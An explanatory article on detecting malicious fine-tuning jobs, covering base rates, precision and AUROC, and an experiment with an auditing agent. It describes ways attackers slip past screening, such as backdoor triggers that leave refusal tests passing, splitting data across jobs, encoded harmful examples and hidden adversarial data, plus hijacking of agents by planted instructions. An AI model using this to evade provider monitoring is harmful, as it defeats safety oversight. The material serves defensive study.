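# False positives and base rates in screening customer fine-tuning jobs for hazardous models

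## How providers screen fine-tuning jobs and what counts as an error

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it learns a style, a task or a body of knowledge that its original training did not give it. Several companies sell this as a service. A customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains one of its models on it, and the customer gets a private version of the model to use. Each request is a fine-tuning job, and the model before the customer's training is the base model.

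Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a pathogen more transmissible. Fine-tuning can undo that training or add knowledge the base model lacked. A hazardous fine-tune is a fine-tuned model that gives dangerous help its base model would not or could not give, whatever the customer intended. A job is malicious if the customer submits it to get such a model, and benign otherwise. The provider has to find the malicious jobs, presumably a tiny minority, without turning away vaccine developers and penetration testers whose data can look much the same.

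### One job, from upload to use

A hypothetical veterinary laboratory wants a model to draft reports on infectious diseases in poultry. Its staff write three hundred example questions, each with the answer a good report would contain, and save them in a text file with one example per line. Following Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the laboratory uploads the file to cloud storage, picks a Gemini model as the base, chooses the number of epochs (training passes over the file) and starts the job. When training ends, the tuned model is available at an endpoint, an address to which the laboratory's software can send questions. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes nearly the same process. A provider can check the job at four points in this process.

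A provider can read the training data before it starts training. The file is often short. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and recommends starting with fifty, while Google Cloud suggests at least 100 to 500. One person could read the poultry file in a day. But the file directly shows only what the customer supplied, and the provider has to infer from it what the model will do after training. Examples that look innocuous individually may still change the model's behaviour when it trains on all of them. A customer can also split the material across several jobs. OpenAI lets a job start from a model that an earlier job produced, so a reviewer who reads only the newest file may be seeing only the last part of the training data.

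The training file is even less informative in reinforcement fine-tuning, where the model writes its own answers during training and is rewarded according to a scoring rule the customer chooses. The provider may have only the questions and the rule to inspect. Fireworks AI, which tunes models whose weights are public, lets customers write the whole training loop, including the loss function (the formula that sets what training pushes the model towards). A check built for lists of questions and answers would have little to examine in these jobs.

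After training, the provider can question the model and grade its answers. OpenAI does this and blocks any model that fails too often in one of 13 safety categories. A single job can leave several usable models, so testing only the final one would leave the others unexamined. OpenAI keeps checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model, from the last three epochs, and Google gives intermediate checkpoints their own endpoints unless the customer asks for only the last one.

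The provider can also examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a text. A provider that holds the model from before and after the job can compare the two to find what the job changed, a method called model comparison or model diffing. The provider then doesn't have to guess the right question to ask the model. But every job changes the model, so a difference means little until someone works out what it does. It can also be hard to choose the "before" model. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) describes an Amazon service that lets companies add their own data at various stages of a model's training, which makes it less obvious which earlier version to use.

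Finally, providers can check how the model is used after deployment. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, since 11 November 2026 companies that resell Gemini or build applications on it can attach an anonymised identifier for each end user to their requests, which lets Google trace a violation to one person without penalising the rest of the project. Usage is the most direct evidence because it shows what people asked and what the model answered, but it comes late and there is a lot of it. Fireworks alone handles more than 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026), though that figure covers all its traffic, not only tuned models.

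Monitoring use also requires the provider to run the model, and some services let customers take the model elsewhere. Crusoe, a cloud company, returns the tuned weights in a portable format that customers can deploy anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), and Together AI also offers a download. If a provider that hosts the model misses a malicious job, it may still notice the misuse months later and switch the model off. It can do neither after a download, so it has to rely entirely on the checks before release.

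### Scores, thresholds and rates

A detector is any procedure that gives a job a risk score, whether it reads the data, questions the model or examines the model's internals. It could be a simple classifier or an auditing agent, which is a language model that uses tools to investigate the job and then reports a score. The provider sets a threshold and flags every job that scores at or above it. The table gives invented results for 1,000 jobs.

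| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign jobs | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All jobs | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened jobs that are malicious, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of malicious jobs that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign jobs that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are malicious, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.

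People confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are false, but the two can differ widely. In the table, the detector wrongly flags 10% of benign jobs, yet more than 92% of its alerts are for benign jobs. Both percentages have the 99 wrongly flagged jobs as their numerator, but the first is a share of all benign jobs and the second is a share of all alerts.

Raising the threshold never raises the detection rate or the false positive rate. To evaluate a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers often report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random malicious job above a random benign one (counting ties as half). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate. This is convenient for comparing detectors in a laboratory, but it also means that a provider cannot tell from AUROC alone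 how many alerts will flag malicious jobs.

These figures are also hard to interpret without a description of the benign jobs they were measured on. A detector that never flags a clothing shop's tone-of-voice job may flag the poultry laboratory's job every time. Benign jobs that resemble malicious ones, like the laboratory's, are called hard negatives, and almost any detector will look good on a test set without them.

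### Innocent customers and safe models

The table sorts jobs by what the customer intended. A provider could just as well sort them by whether the resulting model is safe, and a false positive would then be a flagged model that is safe. The two counts differ because ordinary tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals, leaving an innocent customer with an unsafe model, and because an attacker can fail to produce an unsafe model.

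Suppose 30 of the 990 benign jobs happened to produce hazardous models, and 2 of the 10 malicious jobs failed to produce one. The same 107 alerts might then break down as follows.

| Customer's intent | Resulting model | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Hazardous | 7 | 1 |
| Malicious | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Benign | Hazardous | 20 | 10 |
| Benign | Safe | 79 | 881 |

There are still 99 false positives if errors are defined by the customer's intent, but 80 if they are defined by whether the resulting model is hazardous. Those 80 are 79 safe models from innocent customers and one from an attacker whose job failed. Switching from intent to outcome raises precision from 7.5% to about 25%, since 27 of the 107 flagged models are hazardous, and lowers the detection rate from 80% to 71% (27 of 38), even though the detector is the same. A provider and a critic could therefore quote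 different precision figures for the same detector and both be right.

Which count matters depends on what the provider does with an alert. If it suspends the customer's account or reports the customer to the authorities, intent matters, and the provider has wrongly accused the 20 innocent customers with hazardous models. If it only withholds the model, those 20 alerts were correct because the models are hazardous. OpenAI's procedure fits the milder response because it tells the customer which safety categories the model failed, so that the customer can adjust the data and train again. That is reasonable treatment for someone who meant no harm, but it also gives an attacker feedback on their progress.

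From here on, "false positive" means a flagged job whose customer meant no harm, and "precision" means the share of flagged jobs whose customers did mean harm. We note where a result concerns the safety of the model instead. These definitions are hard to apply in practice because intent is hard to establish. In an experiment, the researchers know which jobs are malicious because they made them. A provider with a real alert usually has a dataset, a model and perhaps a company name, and may never learn what the customer intended.

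### Compliance, backdoors and new knowledge

Detectors also differ in what they measure. A provider may want to know whether the tuned model complies with harmful requests that the base model refused, whether it contains a hidden backdoor, or whether it has acquired hazardous knowledge. Because of how the tests work, evidence that a detector can identify one of these problems is very weak evidence that it can identify the others.

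Compliance is the easiest to test. The provider sends the model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it answers. OpenAI's 13 categories fall under compliance because they concern the content of the model's answers.

A backdoor defeats this test because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or an odd piece of formatting, that the customer planted through the training data. Say an attacker trains a model to drop its refusals only when a message opens with a particular code of eight lower-case letters, of which there are about 209 billion. A provider that sends a thousand harmful requests without the code could get a thousand refusals, and would conclude that the model is as safe as its base. Sending more requests without the code, or grading the responses more strictly, would not help, because none of those requests trigger the harmful behaviour.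 The test's record of catching openly compliant models is therefore no evidence that it would catch this one.

Finding a trigger also doesn't show that a fine-tuning job is an attack. A method that reliably found triggers in a model's internals might well flag the poultry laboratory, which has trained its model to switch to a fixed report format whenever a message starts with a case number. Mechanically, the case number is a trigger. To tell it from an attack, the provider must find out what the trigger makes the model do, which requires testing the model's compliance or knowledge with the trigger in place.

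Testing whether a model complies with harmful requests doesn't measure what it knows. A model that has lost its refusals may answer a question about growing a dangerous virus with confident nonsense, so it is more willing to help but no more able to. Another model may learn real laboratory technique from a customer's documents and continue to refuse harmful requests. It passes the compliance test, but its owner can still extract the technique with questions that don't sound harmful.

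The natural way to test for new knowledge is to compare the base and tuned models' scores on expert questions, but refusals can distort this comparison too. If the base model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions but refuses to give 30 of them, it scores 30. A fine-tuning job that only removes refusals raises the score to 60, which makes it look as if the customer taught the model 30 new answers. To separate the two effects, the provider needs a version of the base model without refusals, which would also score 60, and should count only gains over that version as new knowledge. The distinction may not matter to a provider that asks only whether the tuned model is more dangerous than the base, since the definition of a hazardous fine-tune covers what the base model would not do as well as what it could not do. It does matter for judging a detector, because one that responds to lost refusals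 could score perfectly on a test that doesn't separate the two effects, then miss a job that added knowledge and left the refusals in place.

### Who offers fine-tuning, and how much of it there is

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, and its *Deprecations* page gives the timetable. On 7 May 2026 the company closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July it closed it to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will therefore have no new training files to screen after that date, though it can still monitor the use of tuned models that remain in service.

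Other companies still offer fine-tuning of closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. Google Cloud added reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini models to its console as a preview in September 2026 and made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several of Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Nova Forge is a separate offering. Axios reports that its early customers include the drug developer Nimbus Therapeutics, so life-science companies are among the ordinary customers.

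Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. Under the schedule it had published by June 2026, existing customers can fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027, but new customers can do so only until the base models retire in October 2026. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 only to customers it approves.

Most of these closed models are noticeably weaker than the best models their developers sell. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a generation older than Google's Gemini 4 models, and the listed version of Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024. Starting from a weaker model probably limits the harm a hazardous fine-tune could do.

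The market for tuning open-weight models, which anyone can download, is growing. Besides Fireworks, Together AI and Crusoe, the data company Snowflake now offers tuning in public preview (Snowflake, *Cortex Training*). Google offers tuning for its open Gemma 4 models (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*), and Microsoft added Qwen3 32B and other open-weight models to its service in December 2025. Anyone with enough hardware can tune such a model privately, so screening at these companies can only stop attackers who choose to rent a tuning service.

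Published figures on the volume of fine-tuning are scarce and old. The latest count of customised models appears to be from April 2024, when OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reported that thousands of organisations had trained "hundreds of thousands of models" since August 2023. If that means at least 200,000 in about seven and a half months, OpenAI was producing close to 900 tuned models a day. At that pace, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about nine harmless jobs a day. The figure predates the wind-down and covers one company, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. In Microsoft's more recent *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, an employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of those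 two models, but did not give the number of jobs.

The number of jobs can grow much faster than the number of customers. Lin Qiao, the chief executive of Fireworks, told Observer that some customers tune once a week, some once a day and some every few hours, and that she expects the process to become fully automatic soon. A customer who tunes every four hours submits about 2,200 jobs a year, probably on similar data each time. If that customer is the poultry laboratory, a detector that misclassifies its first job is likely to misclassify many of the rest.

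## How the rarity of attacks determines what an alert means

A reviewer who opens an alert wants to know how likely the customer is to have meant harm. Without further information, that probability is the detector's precision, which depends on the detection rate, the false positive rate, and how common malicious jobs are.

### From base rate to precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects these quantities. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate,

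$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all jobs that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign and flagged, so it covers every alert.

Suppose a provider screens 10,000 jobs and 5 are malicious, an assumed figure because the true number is unknown. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that an auditing agent caught 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the agent would flag 0.562 × 5 = 2.81 malicious jobs and 0.01 × 9,995 = 99.95 benign ones. Precision would be 2.81 / 102.76, or about 2.7%, so a reviewer would open roughly 36 benign jobs for every malicious one.

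The next table repeats the calculation for a much higher and a much lower base rate, with the same detector and 10,000 jobs each time.

| Base rate | Malicious jobs | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | False positive rate at which half the alerts would be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% | 0.57% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 5 | 2.8 | 100 | 2.7% | 0.028% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 100 | 0.056% | 0.00056% |

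The fractions in the last row are averages. At that base rate, most batches of 10,000 jobs would contain no malicious job, and the reviewer would still get 100 alerts.

The last column comes from setting precision to one half. True and false alerts are then equally numerous, so *bd* = (1 − *b*)*f*, and

$$f = \frac{b\,d}{1-b}$$

With 5 malicious jobs in 10,000, this gives 0.0005 × 0.562 / 0.9995, or about 0.028%. The detector could flag fewer than 3 in 10,000 benign jobs, about 36 times fewer than at a 1% false positive rate. It would also have to keep catching 56.2% of the attacks, although raising the threshold normally reduces detection. Demonstrating such a low rate takes a large test. If a detector flags none of *n* benign jobs, the usual 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*, so the provider would need to test about 10,700 independent benign jobs without a false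 alert.

Detecting more attacks raises precision only a little. If the agent caught all 5 malicious jobs and still flagged 1% of benign ones, precision would rise from 2.7% to 4.8%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it slightly more, to 5.3%, even if the agent still missed almost half the attacks.

An alert is still strong evidence. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that a job is malicious by *d*/*f*, here 56.2. This raises the odds from 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000, to about 1 to 36. The job is still probably benign because attacks are so rare. The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence. It lowers the chance that a job is malicious only from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 4,500, because the detector misses nearly half of the attacks.

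### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' rule to the same problem in computer security, where software watches computers for signs of a break-in. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. The paper's introductory example is a medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, yet someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

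For the security case, Axelsson imagined an office with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The machines write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Perhaps two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000, belong to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even for a detector that catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits how useful such a system can be.

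Axelsson's argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. He assumed a single security officer with other duties and required that about half of all alarms be true. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research in power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants, which suggested that operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He expected the officer to start ignoring alarms even if there was time to investigate them all. This expectation may be too pessimistic for fine-tuning. A provider with trained reviewers and a hundred alerts in 10,000 jobs might tolerate a precision far below one half, particularly if a missed attack could do great harm.

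Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and acknowledged that he treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect. In the published tests he compared with his requirement, detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that match known attack patterns came close to meeting it, though he doubted how well those results would generalise. Fine-tuning services handle thousands of jobs rather than a million log records, and the malicious share could be well above 1 in 50,000, so his calculation does not give a base rate for them. But what an alert means still depends on the false positive rate, as it does wherever attacks are rare.

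Detectors have not improved fast enough to solve the problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimated that the best false positive rates for detectors of this kind had fallen about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by considerably more. Axelsson had predicted that harmless data would grow faster than intrusions. Benign fine-tuning jobs could likewise outgrow attacks if customers automate fine-tuning. If benign jobs double and the number of attacks stays the same, precision roughly halves even though the detector hasn't changed.

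### Why accuracy and AUROC conceal the problem

Researchers need many attacks to measure a detection rate, so they build test sets in which attacks are common. This is a sensible way to measure the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, but a summary of the test is misleading when read as a forecast of the detector's performance in service.

Accuracy, the share of all jobs that the detector sorts correctly, is easy to misread. On a test set that is half malicious, the detector from the 10,000-job example has an accuracy of 77.6% and a precision of 98%. On the provider's stream of jobs, its accuracy rises to 99% while its precision drops to 2.7%. A program that never flagged anything would have an even higher accuracy, 99.95%, because it would be wrong only about the 5 malicious jobs. Erbacher rejects accuracy for security work because it gives a correctly ignored harmless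 item the same weight as a caught attack.

AUROC is also misleading, though less obviously. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. Most of that area comes from thresholds that no provider could use, where the detector flags 20%, 50% or 90% of benign jobs. The usable range, below a false positive rate of 1%, covers one-hundredth of the plot's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A detector could catch no attacks in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

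Versions of the auditing agent with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many attacks they catch at a low false positive rate. Egler and colleagues tested the agent with various sets of tools. Two versions had an AUROC of 0.811, but at a false positive rate of 1% one caught 4.2% of attacks and the other 56.2%. A third version, which could only read the training data, had a higher AUROC of 0.849 and caught 23.1%. With 5 malicious jobs in 10,000, the precision of these three versions would be about 0.2%, 2.7% and 1.1%. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the third version, even though the second had the highest precision. The detection rates are rough, because each version was tested on only 100 benign audits, so a single audit determines the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

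*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. More than half of the papers at least partly used unsuitable performance measures. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77% of respondents agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in the field. The review gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. With 100 benign cases for every attack, it produces 100 false alerts for every 99 true ones, even though its ROC curve looks excellent.

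Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision together with the detection rate, and relating false positives to the number of benign cases so that readers can judge the workload. They still consider AUROC useful for comparing detectors, preferably computed only over tolerable false positive rates. They also warn that precision misleads when the test set contains too many attacks. The formula shows that a detector with 98% precision on a half-malicious test set has much lower precision when attacks are rare.

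*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector that reads typed commands to find attackers misusing programs already installed on a computer. In testing, it averaged a precision of 99.8% and a detection rate of 99%. But on a live stream of commands from many client machines, it raised far more false alarms than expected, which Stamp attributed to the base rate. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If about half of the test commands were malicious, the averages imply a false positive rate near 0.24%. At that rate, if only one command in 10,000 were malicious, about 4% of alerts would be true. Ordinary commands unlike those in the training data may also have added to the false alarms, so the base rate may not be the whole explanation.

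### A measured case: detectors of hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) measures the effect on a set of recent detectors, which look for hijacked agents rather than hazardous fine-tunes. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. The detectors examine the record of a finished session and score how likely it is that someone hijacked the agent.

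Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Their own main test set was about half attacks, with 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others. They measured each detector's true and false positive rates on this set, then used the precision formula to calculate, rather than measure, its precision when attacks are rarer.

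One detector, a simple statistical model based on the agent's tool calls and behavior, had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, it caught 77.1% of the attacks in the test data and flagged 19.2% of the sessions without an attack. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and an auditor would have to examine about 203 of every 1,000 sessions. If 1 session in 1,000 were hijacked, precision would be 0.004, or one true alert in 250.

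Few organisations would choose a threshold that flags a fifth of their harmless traffic, and a stricter one would improve these figures. The study partly accounts for this by averaging precision over all thresholds, adjusting for the assumed attack rate and giving most weight to the thresholds where detection rises most. At a 2% attack rate, this detector scored 0.232 on that measure, so the choice of threshold explains some of the problem, but much of it remains.

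Precision depended as much on the mix of benign sessions as on the number of attacks. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are benign sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if every benign session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. The precision of 0.076 is for the test set, where 27% of benign sessions were hard negatives. Similarly, two fine-tuning providers with the same detector and the same base rate could see very different precision if one mainly serves online shops and the other mainly serves drug developers.

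The study also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. On recorded agent runs, its AUROC was nearly the same with an open-weight Llama model (0.930) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934). But under the prompt's own decision rule, precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. Claude's precision fell to 0.054 on the study's main test set, which was synthetic, so neither AUROC nor precision on one dataset was enough to predict precision on another.

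One detector read the full text of each session. The synthetic sessions came from different templates for attacks and harmless cases, and the detector had apparently learned the templates. Its AUROC on these sessions was 0.999, and it raised no false alerts among the 825 harmless ones, which implies a precision of at least 0.771 at a 2% attack rate. On the recorded runs from the other benchmark, its AUROC was 0.520, barely better than guessing.

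These results show that a detector with a high AUROC can still produce alerts that are not useful, with measured rates as well as hypothetical ones. The size of this gap depends heavily on the benign cases. The results do not estimate the precision of any fine-tuning detector, because the attacks are different, the main dataset is synthetic, and none of the attackers tried to evade detection.

### What the percentage counts

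A false positive rate of 1% means little unless we know what it is 1% of. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) raised this problem about an evaluation programme run for DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department. The programme's goal was a false alarm rate of 0.1%, with no unit specified. McHugh argued that the right unit is the data the detector uses to make one decision, which is a single network packet for one system and a whole session between two computers for another.

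In fine-tuning, an alert may concern a single request to a tuned model, one audit of a model, a job or a customer. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs a month from 1,000 customers, ten jobs each. Each job produces three usable copies of the model, which the provider audits separately, and customers send 1,000 requests to the model from each job. Almost all of this activity is benign, so a 1% false positive rate would produce roughly the following numbers of false alerts.

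| Unit of the 1% rate | Decisions per month | False alerts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 1,000 | 10 |
| Job | 10,000 | 100 |
| Audit | 30,000 | 300 |
| Request | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

Working out how many customers the false alerts affect requires knowing whether the detector's errors cluster by customer. If errors on different jobs are independent, the 100 false alerts fall on about 96 customers, nearly a tenth of the total. If the detector makes the same mistake on every job from a given customer, they fall on only 10. A reviewer could clear those 10 much faster, but each would have every job held up. The poultry laboratory that retrains every four hours would get about 22 false alerts a year if errors were independent, and either none or about 2,200 if they clustered.

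The auditing agent's 56.2% and 1% figures are rates per audit. They come from repeated audits of the same few models, including 20 audits of each of five benign models. The 10,000-job example treats them as rates per job, which is reasonable if the provider audits each job once and its benign jobs resemble those five models, but the second condition is a large assumption.

The base rate also depends on whether the provider counts jobs or customers. If a single customer submits all 5 malicious jobs, the base rate is 5 in 10,000 by job and 1 in 1,000 by customer. The provider would have five chances to catch that customer, and if the detector's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of the jobs more than 98% of the time. However, an attacker who has found a method that evades the detector would probably use it in all five.

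Choosing a small unit of analysis can make the workload look hopeless. Erbacher used traffic figures from 2011 to calculate the workload if a detector judged every packet arriving at a large network. At about 120 million packets an hour, wrongly flagging 0.37% of them would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. McHugh reports a related criticism of Axelsson, that screening out packets which cannot carry an attack leaves far fewer decisions and makes a higher false alarm rate tolerable. He accepted this in part. A provider could similarly skip jobs that repeat an approved dataset. If the detector had never flagged those jobs, skipping them would raise its false positive rate, because fewer benign jobs would remain in the denominator, but reviewers would see the same alerts.

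Reporting false alerts per day avoids the choice of denominator, but McHugh pointed out that this figure depends on both the quality of the detector and the amount of data it receives, so nobody can apply it elsewhere without knowing the volume. In his example, a system makes a million decisions a day and sees one to five real intrusions, and the operator can handle fewer than 100 alarms. The false alarm rate then has to be about 0.0095% or lower, and lower still as traffic grows.

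The term "false alarm rate" can mislead because papers define it differently. Erbacher found at least five definitions, including the share of alerts that are false. Under that definition, a 1% false alarm rate in the 10,000-job example would mean about 0.03 false alerts instead of 100.

### What holds when the base rate is unknown

No one knows what share of fine-tuning jobs is malicious. A provider can count the malicious jobs it catches and confirms, but the base rate also includes those it misses. The rate of 5 in 10,000 used here could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

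Despite this uncertainty, most alerts from this detector probably concern innocent customers. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, false alerts outnumber true ones unless more than about 1 job in 57 is malicious. At the roughly 900 tuned models a day that OpenAI's 2024 figure implies, that would mean almost 16 malicious jobs every day. That many attacks is conceivable but seems unlikely, and a provider would probably notice them by other means.

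The review workload also barely depends on the base rate. In 10,000 jobs, the detector produces 99 false alerts if 1 job in 100 is malicious and 100 if none are, so a provider can plan its staffing without knowing how many attackers it has. When two detectors are compared at their chosen thresholds, the one with the larger ratio of detection rate to false positive rate has the higher precision at any base rate, although it may catch fewer attacks.

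The right response to a single alert depends heavily on the base rate of attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 100, more than a third of alerts are true. At 1 in 100,000, only about 1 in 1,800 is, so a provider that suspended every flagged customer would almost always be suspending an innocent one. Choosing a threshold therefore requires weighing the harm from missed attacks against the harm from false alarms over a range of base rates. Further checks can raise precision before the provider acts.

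A single base rate may also not be useful for every job. New accounts may include a larger share of attackers than accounts with years of ordinary use, in which case an alert on a new account would be more likely to be correct. Different attacks also have different base rates and detection rates. Egler and colleagues judged the success of their attacks by whether the tuned models answered harmful requests, so the 56.2% is poor evidence of how often the agent would catch jobs that add hazardous knowledge and leave refusals intact. If the agent caught only 10% of such jobs, and they made up 5 in 10,000 of all jobs, precision for them would be about 0.5%.

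Reviewing alerts gives a provider some information about the base rate. Suppose its staff investigate every alert from 10,000 jobs and find no attack. If the detection rate is 56.2% and the reviewers recognise every attack that triggers an alert, the 95% upper limit on the base rate is about 1 in 1,900. The same result from 100,000 jobs would lower the limit to about 1 in 19,000. But the limit depends on how well the detector works against the methods attackers use. If it catches only 5.6% of attacks, the limit after 100,000 jobs is about 1 in 1,900.

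## Experiments with agents that audit each fine-tuning job

The 56.2% detection rate in the calculations above comes from Egler and colleagues' experiment, which is probably the closest published test of the provider's problem. They gave a language model the training data, the base model and the tuned model for each job, and asked it to rate the danger. They ran this auditor 20 times on each of eight attacks and five benign jobs.

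### The agent and its test jobs

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which worked from written instructions and had no special training for the task. It had six tools. It could read the training file one example at a time or request a summary of the whole file. To produce the summary, a smaller model went through the file in blocks of 100 examples and copied out the suspicious ones. The auditor could also ask the base and tuned models the same question and compare their answers. It could run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in the standard form or in a form adapted to whatever it suspected. The sixth tool ran Python code, which the auditor used mostly to encode and decode text.

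The adapted benchmark matters because several attacked models looked almost safe on the standard one. In one audit, a backdoored model gave harmful answers to about 6% of the requests in their standard form and to about 40% when the auditor added the trigger, which it had found by reading the training data.

The auditor decided which tools to use and when to stop, usually after about 20 turns, and then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserved 9 and 10 for severe, systematic safety failures and described 5 and 6 as some concerning responses in specific contexts. It had to consider whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its answers are specific enough to cause harm, and whether the problem spreads across subjects. The score therefore rates the model, mainly on whether it complies with harmful requests, but the researchers counted an error whenever the score disagreed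 with the job's label, attack or benign.

All eight attacks came from earlier research, and the team confirmed that each produced a model that gives harmful answers. Two were jailbreaks that work when a particular instruction accompanies the request, and two hid harmful exchanges in a code. One used examples of insecure programming, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas (emergent misalignment), and another produced the same behaviour only when a trigger was present. One passed on misbehaviour from another model through data that looks meaningless, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the last, adversarial examples made up 1% of an otherwise harmless dataset.

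Two of the benign jobs used the general-purpose datasets Alpaca and HelpSteer. The three harder ones used protein sequences matched with diseases, text in Kashmiri, and deliberately insecure code for teaching. The researchers trained all 13 models through OpenAI's service, on versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### Results by tool set

With each set of tools, the 20 audits per job gave 160 scores for attacks and 100 for benign jobs. The table shows the share of attack audits that the detector flagged at three false positive rates.

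| Tools | Detection at 0% | Detection at 1% | Detection at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
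| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An auditor that could only question the models did little better than chance because it didn't know what to ask. With access to the training data, it could work out which questions to ask. The summary helped it find the adversarial examples, which made up 1% of the data and which it would probably have missed by sampling a few lines.

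With all tools, the detection rate at zero false positives depends on a single benign audit. At a threshold of 9, the detector flagged 90 of the 160 attack audits (56.2%) and 1 of the 100 benign ones. Removing that false positive requires a threshold of 10, which only 10 attack audits (6.2%) reached. The other 80 flagged attack audits must have scored 9, the same as the benign audit. If that benign audit had scored 8, the detector would have caught 56.2% of attacks with no false positives.

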